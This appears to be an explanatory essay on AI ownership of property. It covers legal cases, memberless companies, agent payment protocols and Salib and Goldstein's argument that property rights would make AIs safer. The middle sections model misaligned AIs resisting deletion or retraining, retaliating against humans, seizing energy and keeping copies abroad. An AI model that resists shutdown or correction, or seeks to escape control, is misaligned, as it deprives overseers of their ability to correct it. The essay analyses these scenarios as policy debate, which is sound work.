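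A US appeals court had reached a similar result in 2022, holding that an inventor must be human. An Australian judge sided with Thaler in 2021, but a higher court overturned the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent that names DABUS as the inventor, although its patent office doesn't examine whether applications meet the legal tests for an invention.

Thaler also tried to register a copyright in a picture that another of his systems had made. In March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. It reasoned partly that, under the US Copyright Act, a copyright belongs to the author from the moment the work exists, which makes little sense if the author can't own anything. The act also measures the length of many copyrights by the author's life and provides for the author's widow or widower.

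Under these rulings, text that an agent writes without any creative contribution from a human may belong to nobody in the United States, in which case anyone may copy it. Money is different, because the $20 a customer pays an AI agent is somebody's property both before and after the payment. The agent in our example can therefore earn money by selling answers that may have no owner. Ohio's rule on attribution couldn't do much about this, because federal law governs patents and copyrights.

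### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for paying for the damage they cause. Parliament discussed the idea alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. A robot would need assets to pay damages, so the plan would probably have led to some form of robot property.

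In 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against giving robots legal personality in the EU, partly because they worried that manufacturers would escape responsibility. The European Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 the European Parliament, which had raised the idea in 2017, concluded that AI systems did not need it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not create it either. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, instead treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects.

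European and American legislators both started from the problem of how to compensate people harmed by AI. In 2017 this seemed to be a reason to give robots legal personhood, but it has since become the usual argument against doing so.

### A company with nobody in it

An AI might not need to be a person if it can direct one. The law professor Shawn Bayern described a way of arranging this in 2014, using a limited liability company, the most common form for small American businesses. The owners of such a company are its members, and they can run it under almost any agreement they like. The method has five steps:

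1. A human founds a company and is its only member.
2. She writes an operating agreement that binds the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers money or other assets to the company.
4. She resigns as a member.
5. The company carries on with no members, under an agreement that nobody is left to change.

A company run by software is still a legal person, so it can own a warehouse, sign contracts and hire a lawyer to defend its title. The software makes every decision about the warehouse, although it owns nothing itself.

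Courts would probably not accept Bayern's proposal for a company with no members. Under a model statute that many states have adopted in some form, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who studied the proposal in 2018, thinks judges would refuse to read statutes written for groups of owners as allowing a company with none. As a fallback, Bayern proposes that two companies own each other, so that each has a member and no human owns either. A judge who disliked the first arrangement would probably dislike the second too, though it is harder to fault on the statute's text alone. No court appears to have ruled on either.

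Banks are a more immediate obstacle. When a company opens an account, American banks generally have to identify at least one human with significant responsibility for managing the company. A company without members could hire a human manager to satisfy the bank, but that person could then, in practice, empty the account. If the company keeps its money in tokens instead, it doesn't need a bank, but the money is as hard to spend as the money in any other wallet.

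Statutes for decentralised autonomous organisations offer a safer version of the same thing. These organisations keep their money on a blockchain and make decisions through published code, usually after members vote. A 2021 Wyoming law lets them register as limited liability companies and be managed by an algorithm. Each must keep a registered agent in the state, and it dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022 and Utah in 2023. Both states have since decided that an AI cannot be a legal person, so the code that runs an organisation there cannot own the organisation's property.

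Registration matters because judges have looked for people to hold responsible when an organisation is unregistered. In 2024, a federal judge in California let an investor's suit proceed on the theory that Lido, which had never registered, was an ordinary partnership. Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, and the defendants included several large investment firms. If an AI set up an unregistered organisation, the law might treat the organisation's human token holders as the owners of everything it controlled.

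Companies are also easy to multiply. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises Claudio Zucca's argument that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could split one business among many entities, each with very little capital. Suppose an AI-run business divides $50,000 equally among fifty companies. A victim who wins $30,000 against one of them collects only $1,000. Zucca is writing about AIs as legal persons, but owners can do the same with ordinary companies wherever registration is cheap. Ohio's bill would let a victim pursue the parent company if someone had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary.

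### Wallets and payments

In commercial practice, most agents that spend money are authorised users who spend someone else's funds within limits set for them. In September 2025, Google published a payment protocol for agents that relies on signed permissions called mandates. A user who wants concert tickets can sign a mandate in advance that sets a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent attaches it to the purchase, and the seller and the bank can check that the user agreed to those terms. OpenAI and Stripe released a rival protocol the same month, in which the agent passes the seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a fixed amount and for a limited time.

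In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets an AI agent pay a website without an account or a card. It is named after error code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web reserved in the 1990s and almost nobody used. When an agent requests data from a website, the site replies with the code, a price and a wallet address. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment attached, usually in a stablecoin (a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar). The website's operator doesn't have to know who owns the agent's wallet.

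Even here, the agent rarely holds the key by itself. Coinbase's wallets for agents, introduced in February 2026, keep the key in protected hardware where the AI model can't read it, and the customer sets limits on each transaction and session. These restrictions protect the customer if someone tricks the agent, but they also give the agent less control than the one in our example. Some developers have given an agent sole control of a key, but the large companies don't sell that arrangement.

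In July 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to support Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot with an account on X. Strangers later created a joke cryptocurrency that the chatbot promoted, and by October the chatbot's wallet held tokens worth more than $1 million on paper. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet throughout. He later announced a foundation to look after the assets for the chatbot. Under that arrangement, the chatbot would be something like the beneficiary of a trust, except that it can't sue the trustee.

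AIs have also run small businesses. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices. Over about a month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. In 2026, Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent named Luna a budget of about $100,000 to run it. Luna could hire staff and decide what to sell, but Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employed the workers. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, both agents were claimants, who could manage the business but not sell it or stop its owners from closing it.

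### A new kind of property on top of the old ones

England's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 became law on 2 December 2025. Its one substantive section ends a doubt that went back to 1885, when a judge said that personal property had no third category besides things that can be possessed and claims that can be enforced. Judges had been treating bitcoin as property since about 2019, but a defendant could still argue that they were wrong.

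Under the act, a thing is not disqualified from being property merely because it falls outside the two old categories. Parliament kept those categories and didn't define a new one, so judges will decide, case by case, which things qualify and what their owners can do with them. This is what Mahoney and Thelen call layering, because a short new rule was added to a large body of old law and nobody had to give anything up. The same approach would be a natural way to admit AI owners. A one-section act could provide that an owner is not disqualified merely because it is an AI, and leave the rest to the courts.

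But this act doesn't add any new owners. Its immediate effect is to make it easier for a human to claim the contents of an AI agent's wallet, as the following case shows.

### Who gets the $50,000?

Suppose our agent's developer owes $400,000 and goes bankrupt in the United States. The wallet is the only thing of value connected with her. The agent earned the money in it by selling answers, and only the agent has the key.

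The agent can't own the money, because it isn't a legal person. It can't make contracts either, so a court would probably treat the contracts with customers as the developer's and the payments as her income. In an American bankruptcy, nearly everything the debtor owns, "wherever located and by whomever held", passes into an estate for the benefit of creditors. The trustee who manages the estate would therefore get title to the $50,000, even though the developer can't spend it.

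Customers who paid in advance for answers they never got might say that some of the money is still theirs. Whether it is depends mainly on the terms they accepted. When the crypto lender Celsius failed, a judge ruled in 2023 that about $4.2 billion in customers' interest-bearing accounts belonged to the company, because its terms of use had transferred ownership to it. A New Zealand court reached the opposite result in 2020, finding that the exchange Cryptopia held customers' coins in trust. Our agent's customers bought a service, so they are almost certainly ordinary creditors. If the trustee recovers the whole $50,000 and we ignore fees, each creditor gets 12.5 cents on the dollar, so a customer owed $80 gets $10.

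Recovering it is harder. The trustee can order the developer to hand over the key, but the developer doesn't have it. A better option is to go through the server. Because the developer rented it, the trustee can take over her account with the hosting company and have an engineer copy the key from the machine's memory or change the program so that it signs a transfer. Both methods may fail if the key sits in protected hardware and the developer locked the program against changes.

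What the trustee can do then depends on the type of token. If the $50,000 is in a stablecoin, the trustee can get a court order and ask the issuer to freeze the coins at that address. Some issuers can also cancel frozen coins and issue replacements to the rightful owner. If the money is in bitcoin, there is no issuer to ask. The trustee may still be able to recover payments that the agent makes after the bankruptcy begins, but only by suing the people who received them, one at a time.

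Meanwhile, the trustee has to keep paying for the server. A trustee would ordinarily save money by cancelling the debtor's subscriptions, but here that could destroy the only copy of the key.

The result would be different if the developer had put the wallet in one of Bayern's companies and resigned. The company is a separate legal person, so its assets aren't hers and her creditors can't simply take them. The trustee could still argue that the company was a sham, or that the developer gave the money away while insolvent, since American law lets a trustee undo many such gifts made in the previous two years. If both arguments failed, the agent would keep its working capital, and the courts would protect it against the developer.

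English law would produce much the same result. A trustee in bankruptcy takes over the bankrupt person's property, and before December 2025 someone could have objected that tokens weren't property at all. The 2025 act removes that objection, so a law that seems to advance digital ownership would in this case help humans take a wallet away from an AI.

### Title and control move apart

The new statutes have taken nothing away from AIs in practice, because no AI had legal title to anything before they passed. None of these states put the ban in its constitution, so a later legislature could repeal it by an ordinary majority. But The Regulatory Review points out that none of the laws expires or comes up for review, so they will stay in force unless reformers persuade a majority to repeal them.

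Agents' control over money is changing faster, and in the other direction. Each payment protocol gives developers a standard way to let an agent spend money and makes it cheaper for the next business to do the same. The amounts are still small, and almost all of this control is revocable. The records these tools keep matter more for the future. They show who authorised an agent, how much it may spend and when its permission ends. A country that later wanted to let AI agents own property within limits would need those records, and it could adapt systems that banks already trusted.

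Other reforms will get harder. If AIs direct property mainly through human-owned companies, the official records will show human owners, and no government will know how much of the economy AIs control. Governments could not then tell whether AIs had exceeded a cap on their holdings. Taking control back from AIs would also become harder, because governments would have to interfere with companies whose human shareholders had done nothing wrong and might depend on the profits.

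Because of this gap, humans also cannot make AIs a promise that a court would enforce. If Ayrey promised Truth Terminal a tenth of its token profits, or Andon Labs promised Luna a share of the shop's earnings, neither agent could sue for the money.

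## Arguments for and against letting AIs own property

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars who proposed the A-corp, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that capable AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, because this would make humans safer. An AI agent that can't sue for a promised share of its earnings has little reason to count on the money, which they think puts humans in danger. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve anything.

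### The premises

The argument combines four predictions about AI with a fact about the law:

1. Companies will build AIs that can make and carry out long-term plans at least as well as humans.
2. Some of these AIs will be misaligned, meaning that they will pursue goals their makers didn't want.
3. They will reason strategically, so they will anticipate what humans are likely to do to them.
4. They will be moderately powerful. Humans won't reliably control them, but they won't be sure of winning a fight either.
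5. Under present law, an AI belongs to a company that may delete or retrain it at will, and the police and courts will support the company.

A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to prevent it. The company is also likely to be too careless about the danger of retaliation, because it gets all the benefit of a shutdown, while the AI might retaliate against anyone who could help the company enforce its rights.

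The fourth premise limits the case for rights to AIs of intermediate power. Humans can switch off a weak system, such as GPT-4, and an AI that could win any fight may have no need to bargain. Salib and Goldstein expect the range between these extremes to be wide.

### Why both sides attack

They model the situation as a game in which humans and AIs each choose once between attacking and ignoring the other. Humans attack by permanently shutting down or retraining the AIs. AIs attack by permanently taking away humans' power to pursue their own goals.

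| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans therefore do better by attacking in both cases, and so do AIs. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side ends up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other.

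Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some resources, and that attacking is better than having to defend. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and the danger would come from mistrust alone. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

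Treating each side as a single player is more questionable. An AI that expects other AIs to help humans stop it has less to gain from attacking, and rival companies and governments may not agree to attack either. The model probably fits best when most of the capable AIs are copies of one system with the same goals.

Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help much, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing to lose.

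### Why a ban on deletion isn't enough

If the law forbids companies to delete AIs but still lets them take nearly everything the AIs produce, then in the model AIs that obey get 1,500 and the humans exploiting them get 3,500. AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone, so the result is peaceful even though the AIs are exploited.

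The peace depends heavily on the payoffs. Humans have to give up more than 1,000 of their 5,000 to keep the AIs from rebelling, but less than 2,000 for exploitation to remain worthwhile to humans. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could give up at most 999, which is too little to satisfy the AIs, so both sides would attack again.

AIs would also find it hard to trust that humans would keep protecting their property. Whatever AIs gain from the protection, humans lose, so humans would always be tempted to withdraw it.

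### How repeated trade changes the game

Trade is different because both sides gain. Humans own computer chips that an AI wants, and the AI might be able to design a vaccine that humans want. Without a court, whoever delivers first risks getting nothing in return. In the model, each side gets 3 from an honest exchange and 1 if there is no deal. If one side cheats, it gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Both expect the other to cheat, so they don't trade. If a court makes cheats compensate their victims, a cheat gets only 2, so both sides keep their promises.

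A successful attack yields 5,000 and a single trade yields each side only 3, but an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that humans and AIs who expect to keep trading will both prefer peace.

Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because no court would be left to enforce it against the winner. Courts could enforce contracts for ordinary sales, because these are small enough for them to handle. But the AI would also need property rights, or its owner could confiscate the chips it had earned. Confiscation can also discourage trade more widely. After the Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism, foreign merchants became reluctant to lend to any Portuguese merchant. The AI would need the right to sue for harm as well, since otherwise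 humans could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

The argument has three weaknesses. The first concerns patience. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and suggest that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed. That isn't always true. If δ is the discount factor from one exchange to the next, then an endless series of exchanges is worth

3/(1 − δ),

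which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, this requires each side to value gains a year from now at more than about 80 percent of the same gains today, which seems reasonable. With one exchange a month, the figure is 99.3 percent, and a less patient player would attack however long the trade could last. What matters is how quickly the gains from trade build up compared with what an attacker could seize.

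The second weakness is that war remains a possible outcome. Let V be the total value of continued trade to each side.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs trade | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | V each |

If V is above 5,000, each side does best to trade if the other trades and to attack if the other attacks, so each has to trust the other. Humans should trade only if they think the chance of an immediate attack is below about 9 percent when V is 5,100, 50 percent when V is 6,000, and about 83 percent when V is 10,000. In this model, property rights make peace possible and large gains from trade make it more robust, but neither guarantees it.

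Third, the model keeps the prize for attacking fixed at 5,000, even though trade makes both sides richer and therefore more valuable targets. If AIs use their earnings to become stronger, they are also more likely to win. In Powell's account of war, larger gains from peace help offset a shift in power but don't stop it. Salib and Goldstein recognize this danger and would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities wholly private.

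The evidence on human trade and peace is mildly encouraging. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war, and none of these cases involved one side becoming vastly more capable than the other.

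### Will AIs want what humans can supply?

AIs that can get nothing useful from humans have no reason to keep trading with them. They might buy land, metals and power stations, but those sales end once AIs own most of what they want. Trade can protect humans in the long run only if AIs continue to value human work.

Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to become more efficient than humans at every task that AIs value, but they argue that trade could still continue. Their example is Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300, but Alice still hires her because doing the taxes herself would cost $500 in lost billing. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in doing taxes because she gives up less by doing them.

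An AI isn't short of time as Alice is, because it can copy itself, but each copy needs chips and electricity. If chips are scarce, an AI may prefer to pay a human to repair its servers and use the chips for something more valuable. Humans don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy is what limits the AI, Salib and Goldstein themselves say its incentive is to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

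Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage, even when chips are limited. Suppose a repair would take an AI two hours of chip time or a human five hours of work. If an hour of chip time is worth $100 to the AI, it will pay up to $200 for the repair, or $40 per hour of the human's work. If chips become so plentiful that an hour is worth $1, it will pay at most $2, or 40 cents an hour, which the human can't live on despite still having a comparative advantage.

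Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than working alone, but a powerful AI might also be able to take what it wants. Suppose the AI pays a human $100 for a five-hour repair that saves it $200, for a gain of $100. If it could earn $150 by taking the land and energy that support the human during those five hours, it would do better without the human.

The safety argument therefore seems most convincing for a limited but possibly long period, when AIs are strong enough to resist control but would still lose a lot by fighting, and when human work is still worth buying. After that, human property would need some other protection. One suggestion is that AIs would respect it for fear that their own might be taken next.

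### Growth and the right to wages

In a companion article, *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein also argue that letting AIs own property would promote economic growth. They compare company-owned AIs to unfree human workers. A worker who can't keep any earnings has little reason to look for more productive work, and a master often doesn't know where that work is. An AI that owned its labour would have a reason to find the customers who valued that labour most. Harsimony (2026), in *Personhood for digital minds is good*, adds that such an AI would invest more and look for its own niche.

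The economic argument for ownership is weaker for AIs than for humans. A company that rents out its model already sells the model's labour to whoever pays, and it can train the model to work hard without wages. The argument matters more when an AI knows of opportunities that its owner can't see. Even then, the owner could let the AI manage assets without owning them, much as Roman slaves managed a peculium.

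Guive Assadi argues that giving AIs a right to their wages would make it profitable for developers to build AIs that are willing to repay them. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on an AI that will earn $300 million. If the developer owns the AI, it collects the $300 million whether or not the AI would have chosen to hand it over. If the wages belong to the AI, the developer gets only what the AI chooses to repay. The developer makes $50 million if the AI repays half its wages and loses $70 million if it repays a tenth. A training method that raised repayment from 50 to 90 percent of wages would be worth $120 million to the developer.

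Daniel Filan objects that such rights might amount to a pause on AI development. In the example, nobody would fund the AI unless they expected it to repay at least a third of its earnings. If no developer knew how to build an AI that would repay that much, investment would stop.

One reply is that the rule would stop only projects whose developers didn't trust their own AIs to pay them back, and that these are good projects to delay. The delay would end once developers learned to build more trustworthy AIs. This is reasonable if every major country adopts the rule, but if only one does, developers can build the same AIs elsewhere.

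Investors might prefer that each new AI start with a court-enforceable debt of $100 million plus interest. That would sustain investment in development, but it would also weaken Assadi's incentive, because a developer that can collect in court has less reason to care whether the AI wants to pay. A developer could also train its AI to hand over everything it earns. The AI would then own its wages only briefly, and the result would be practically the same as letting only humans own property. An AI eager to enrich its developer might also be willing to harm everyone else to do so.

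### The fear of a "rights monster"

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre think that almost any rights for AIs would lead to disaster. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they first argue that deserving the kind of personhood humans have requires a lasting conscious self, and that current systems probably lack one. Companies own things without being conscious, so this argument has little bearing on property. The second part of their case, about giving AIs the legal status of companies, is directly relevant.

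The main objection is that property rights would make AI agents harder to control. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, writes that the purpose of rights is freedom from control. If an agent legally owned the $50,000 in a wallet, the developer would need a court's permission to take the money, even if the agent was using it to rent servers that the developer couldn't shut down.

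Hoel and Aguirre also warn about machine corporations. They report that Delaware is exploring a kind of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*, according to *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026). Companies have acquired many of the rights of persons over the centuries, and an AI that ran one could use them all. In the United States, these include the right to spend money to influence elections.

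The third objection is that property rights for AIs would lead to other rights. People sympathise with AIs more readily than with companies, and AIs can argue for their own rights. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* argues that, because law develops by analogy, a lawyer could also build a case for AI personhood on precedents about companies or intelligent animals. Hoel adds that if AIs ever got the vote, they could outnumber human voters by copying themselves.

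History gives this objection some support. American companies could own property and make contracts long before the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that they could spend without limit on independent political advertising. But companies have never won the right to vote for Congress, and unmarried women owned property for centuries without gaining the vote. Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants, who can't vote in federal elections. These cases show that partial rights can last a long time. Unlike these earlier property owners, however, AIs might be more persuasive than the people setting the limits. Each extra right could also make the next harder to refuse, as in the model of the ruler who declined a constitution.

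In reply to the objection about control, Alexander and Simon (2026) conclude in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would let humans suspend a dangerous AI even if it had a fundamental right to continue existing, provided that they stored its state so that they could restart it. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. If the law allows suspension of an AI with a right to exist, it should also allow suspension of one that merely owns property. A trustee could manage the AI's account while it was switched off. This answers the worry that rights would make an off-switch illegal, but not the worry that a rich AI could keep copies of itself abroad or hire people to protect it.

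The two camps disagree mainly about what would happen if AIs could not own property. Hoel and Aguirre compare AI ownership with a world in which humans stay in control, while Salib and Goldstein compare it with one in which humans are already losing control. If developers can reliably control AIs, letting AIs own property adds a danger and gains little safety. If they can't, refusing property rights leaves capable AIs with no property to lose by resisting human control.

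### One business, a hundred companies

Salib and Goldstein also argue that property would let the law discipline AIs. Once an AI has money and plans for it, the threat of a fine gives it a reason to behave. This works only if the AI, or the company it runs, has enough money to pay for the harm it might do.

In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Zucca describes the danger of a business being split among many thinly funded companies. Such a split would defeat this kind of discipline. Limited liability would let the owners risk only what each company held, so they would have less reason to pay for safety.

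Suppose an AI-run business operates 100 delivery robots and has $5 million. Each robot has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs the victim $1 million. A safety upgrade costs $3,000 a year per robot and halves the risk. On average, it prevents $5,000 of harm a year per robot, so it is worth buying.

| | One company with 100 robots | 100 companies with one robot each |
|---|---|---|
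| Money in each company | $5 million | $50,000 |
| What a victim collects | Usually the full $1 million | $50,000 |
| Yearly damages that the upgrade saves | About $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Yearly cost of the upgrade | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Does the owner buy it? | Yes | No |

The business has the same robots and money in both cases, but after the split the owner no longer has a financial reason to be careful. A law requiring every company to hold $50,000 wouldn't help, because each of the hundred companies already holds that much. Putting five robots in each company wouldn't be enough either. Each company would hold $250,000, but the upgrade would save only $1,250 per robot. The owner would buy it only if each company had more than about twelve robots.

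Many AI entities may also run on the same model, so a single flaw could harm many people at once. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that all 100 robots crash on the same day and do $100 million of damage. Even if the business isn't split up, it can pay only $5 million. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the business's expected loss is only $5,000, so it wouldn't spend $50,000 a year on checks that would prevent the crash.

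Insurance regulators commonly require an insurer to hold enough money to survive all but the worst 0.5 percent of years. The undivided robot business would pass that test with $4 million, because the shared crash is too rare to count. Zucca makes this point about capital rules in general and argues that the model developer's incentive is the decisive one. The developer is best placed to find the flaw but bears only a small fraction of the harm under current rules.

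Zucca's argument concerns limited liability, so it doesn't directly rule out AI ownership. A legislature could let AIs own property but make them liable for everything they have. But an AI that divided its money among a thousand copies would get much the same protection as limited liability if the law treated each copy as a separate owner, because a victim can't collect from a copy with an empty account.

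### A company that AIs run and humans own

The A-corp is a compromise in which AIs manage property and humans keep the shares. Whoever holds its master key can give other AIs limited permissions, such as inspecting a home network without changing anything or spending up to $100. A bank can check the digital signature on a request without working out which AI sent it. Any action with a valid signature binds the A-corp, so it can't escape a debt by claiming that an AI exceeded its instructions.

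Arbel and colleagues expect these companies to turn into coherent actors that respond to fines. An AI manager needs money and chips for its projects, so it will share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Careless managers will lose their companies' assets, so the surviving companies will be well run.

The A-corp largely addresses the objection that nobody would be responsible for what AIs do, because owners would have to identify themselves publicly and a change of ownership would take effect only once recorded. It addresses the objection about control less well, because it is the kind of machine corporation that Hoel and Aguirre fear. They want humans to control AI systems, and an owner who never looks at the accounts has only the legal power to do so.

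It also doesn't solve Zucca's problem. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability at first, partly to encourage people to use the new form. They expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage owners from creating too many A-corps, and observe that AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has to pay people to run each subsidiary, while AIs could do the paperwork for a hundred robot companies very cheaply. Arbel and colleagues are willing to make it easier for courts to reach the owners' money or, if necessary, to abolish limited liability for A-corps. If the owner of the robots had to pay every victim in full, and could afford to, they would gain nothing by dividing the business.

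The A-corp also gives AIs less of a stake in peace than the safety argument requires. If the human owners can take all the profits, the AI manager is closer to a Roman slave with a peculium than to a trading partner. The law could require an A-corp to reserve some chips or money for the AIs that run it, but that would be a step towards AI ownership.

The A-corp would be fairly easy to reverse compared with full AI ownership. A legislature could stop registering new ones or require human managers, and it would know whom to contact about the existing ones. Opposition would come from human shareholders, who might not know how to run the business themselves.

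### Granting some rights and withholding others

A legislature could also let AIs own property directly but withhold other rights. Leibo and colleagues favour tailoring each combination of rights and responsibilities to a practical problem, without first settling what a person is. Salib and Goldstein, for example, would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, but would give them no right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or hide what they were doing. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. Harsimony would give AIs market rights and liability now and leave voting rights for later.

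This partly answers the slippery-slope objection, because the law would state in advance where AI rights end. But money is especially useful for winning further rights, since it pays for lawyers, lobbyists and advertising. A legislature that wanted the limits to last would probably also have to ban political spending by AIs that own property. Some of the other limits would be hard to enforce. For example, officials can't stop an AI from copying itself unless they can tell which programs are copies.

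Lawmakers could withdraw rights one at a time, for example by ending AI ownership of land while still allowing AIs to hold bank accounts. Withdrawing every right would be harder if several countries were involved. Chesterman thinks that if one state gave AI systems legal personality, others would probably recognise it. An AI that lost its rights at home might then move its business to a country that still protected them. Utah's ban on recognising AI personhood wouldn't stop this, because Utah can't cancel a title that another country enforces.

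### Registration and capital

Any of these arrangements could include registration and capital requirements. Hoel and Aguirre want developers to register their AIs and ensure that people can read an AI's decisions in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. Advocates of letting AIs own property also have reason to want a register, because buyers and lenders need to know who owns what.

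A register would also make Zucca's remedies possible. One is to combine the liabilities of all entities under common control. In the robot example, a victim could then claim against the whole $5 million, and the safety upgrade would again be worth buying. But this would not be enough for a crash that affects every robot at once. For such failures, the abstract on Legal Theory Blog calls for developers to hold capital and bear nearly all the losses that the businesses using their models can't pay. In the example, this is about $95 million of the $100 million. Zucca contrasts this with the rule that banks which bundle loans and sell them to investors must keep at least 5 percent of the risk.

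These rules answer the objection about unpaid victims better than the A-corp does, but they don't address the loss of control. High capital requirements could make it worse, because only the richest developers and AIs could meet them. The agent with $50,000 would have to find a sponsor or leave the market.

Registration and capital rules would be the easiest arrangements to reverse, since a legislature could relax them without taking anyone's property. They would also make the other arrangements easier to reverse, because a government must be able to find AI owners to limit them or buy them out. But AIs would have reason to be wary of a register, because a hostile government could use it to identify exactly what to confiscate.

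The safety argument for AI property rights is weaker if humans can cancel those rights at any moment, because AIs have a reason to stay peaceful only if they expect to keep trading and to keep what they earn. Setting an expiry date would not solve this. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attack becomes more attractive than trade once fewer than 1,667 exchanges remain. With one exchange a day, that would happen about four and a half years before the rights expired. Each side would also foresee the other's temptation and might attack earlier.

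Humans could instead keep the power to stop granting new rights while promising to honour existing titles, much as Idaho's law preserved the status of existing companies. AIs that already owned property would have much less reason to fight a change in the law. But they would keep everything they had, and their wealth could continue to grow.

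## Whether AI owners would leave human property alone

Salib and Goldstein's argument for peace weakens once AIs no longer want to buy anything from humans. Guive Assadi thinks human property could be safe even then. In the world he described to Filan, AIs do all the useful work, perhaps by 2100, and humans live on income from assets they still own, such as land and company shares. AIs own most of the economy because they earn more and invest their earnings. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property almost regardless of what humans do.

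The economist Robin Hanson had a similar idea in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared humans living among far more capable robots to a retiree choosing a country to live in. The retiree has few skills to sell, so she mostly cares whether the locals are law-abiding enough to respect her savings. Hanson hoped that robots would keep the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, and Assadi tries to explain why they would.

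### The fear of being next

Property in Alaska, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the US Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the property among all other Americans, who would get about $3,000 each. They would also win any war that followed. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they leave Alaska alone mainly because seizing its property would make every other owner wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they build stop building, which leaves less for anyone to buy.

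His argument about AIs has five premises:

1. Secure property is a focal point, a solution to a coordination problem that people adopt because each expects the others to adopt it. It doesn't require affection, shared values or equal military strength.
2. AIs that can earn, own and invest will come to depend on secure property.
3. If some AIs took humans' property, other owners, including other AIs, would fear that they were next, and would work and invest less.
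4. Any new rule that shut humans out would cost AIs more than it yielded.
5. AIs will join the economy gradually, while they still need to work with humans, so they will inherit human property law and come to depend on it.

If this is right, AIs don't need to share human values to leave human property alone. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, which would be safer for it than starting a revolution. Assadi makes an exception for AIs that want to hurt people, since property rights give them no reason to stop.

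Alaska is a weak test of the argument because other Americans' fear of being expropriated next is only one of several things protecting Alaskans. Filan points out that Alaskans own guns and could inflict losses on invaders, and that other Americans can easily imagine themselves in the same position. Alaskans also produce oil and fish. A better test would be a group that was weak, unproductive and unlike everyone else.

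Assadi also argues that respect for property doesn't come from human nature. Hunter-gatherers generally expect a good hunter to share his kill, and they ridicule, shun and sometimes murder one who refuses. Secure private property came later, with large societies that needed it, so AIs could adopt it for the same reasons without human instincts. But the example shows that the rules of ownership change when the economy does. An economy of AIs might need secure property for AIs without needing to protect the property of humans.

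### How much fear would be enough?

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the rule that a powerful AI would take a human's property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the human might produce with it. If humans produce nothing, only the cost of stealing protects them. Assadi argues that the AI would also have to count the damage to its own security.

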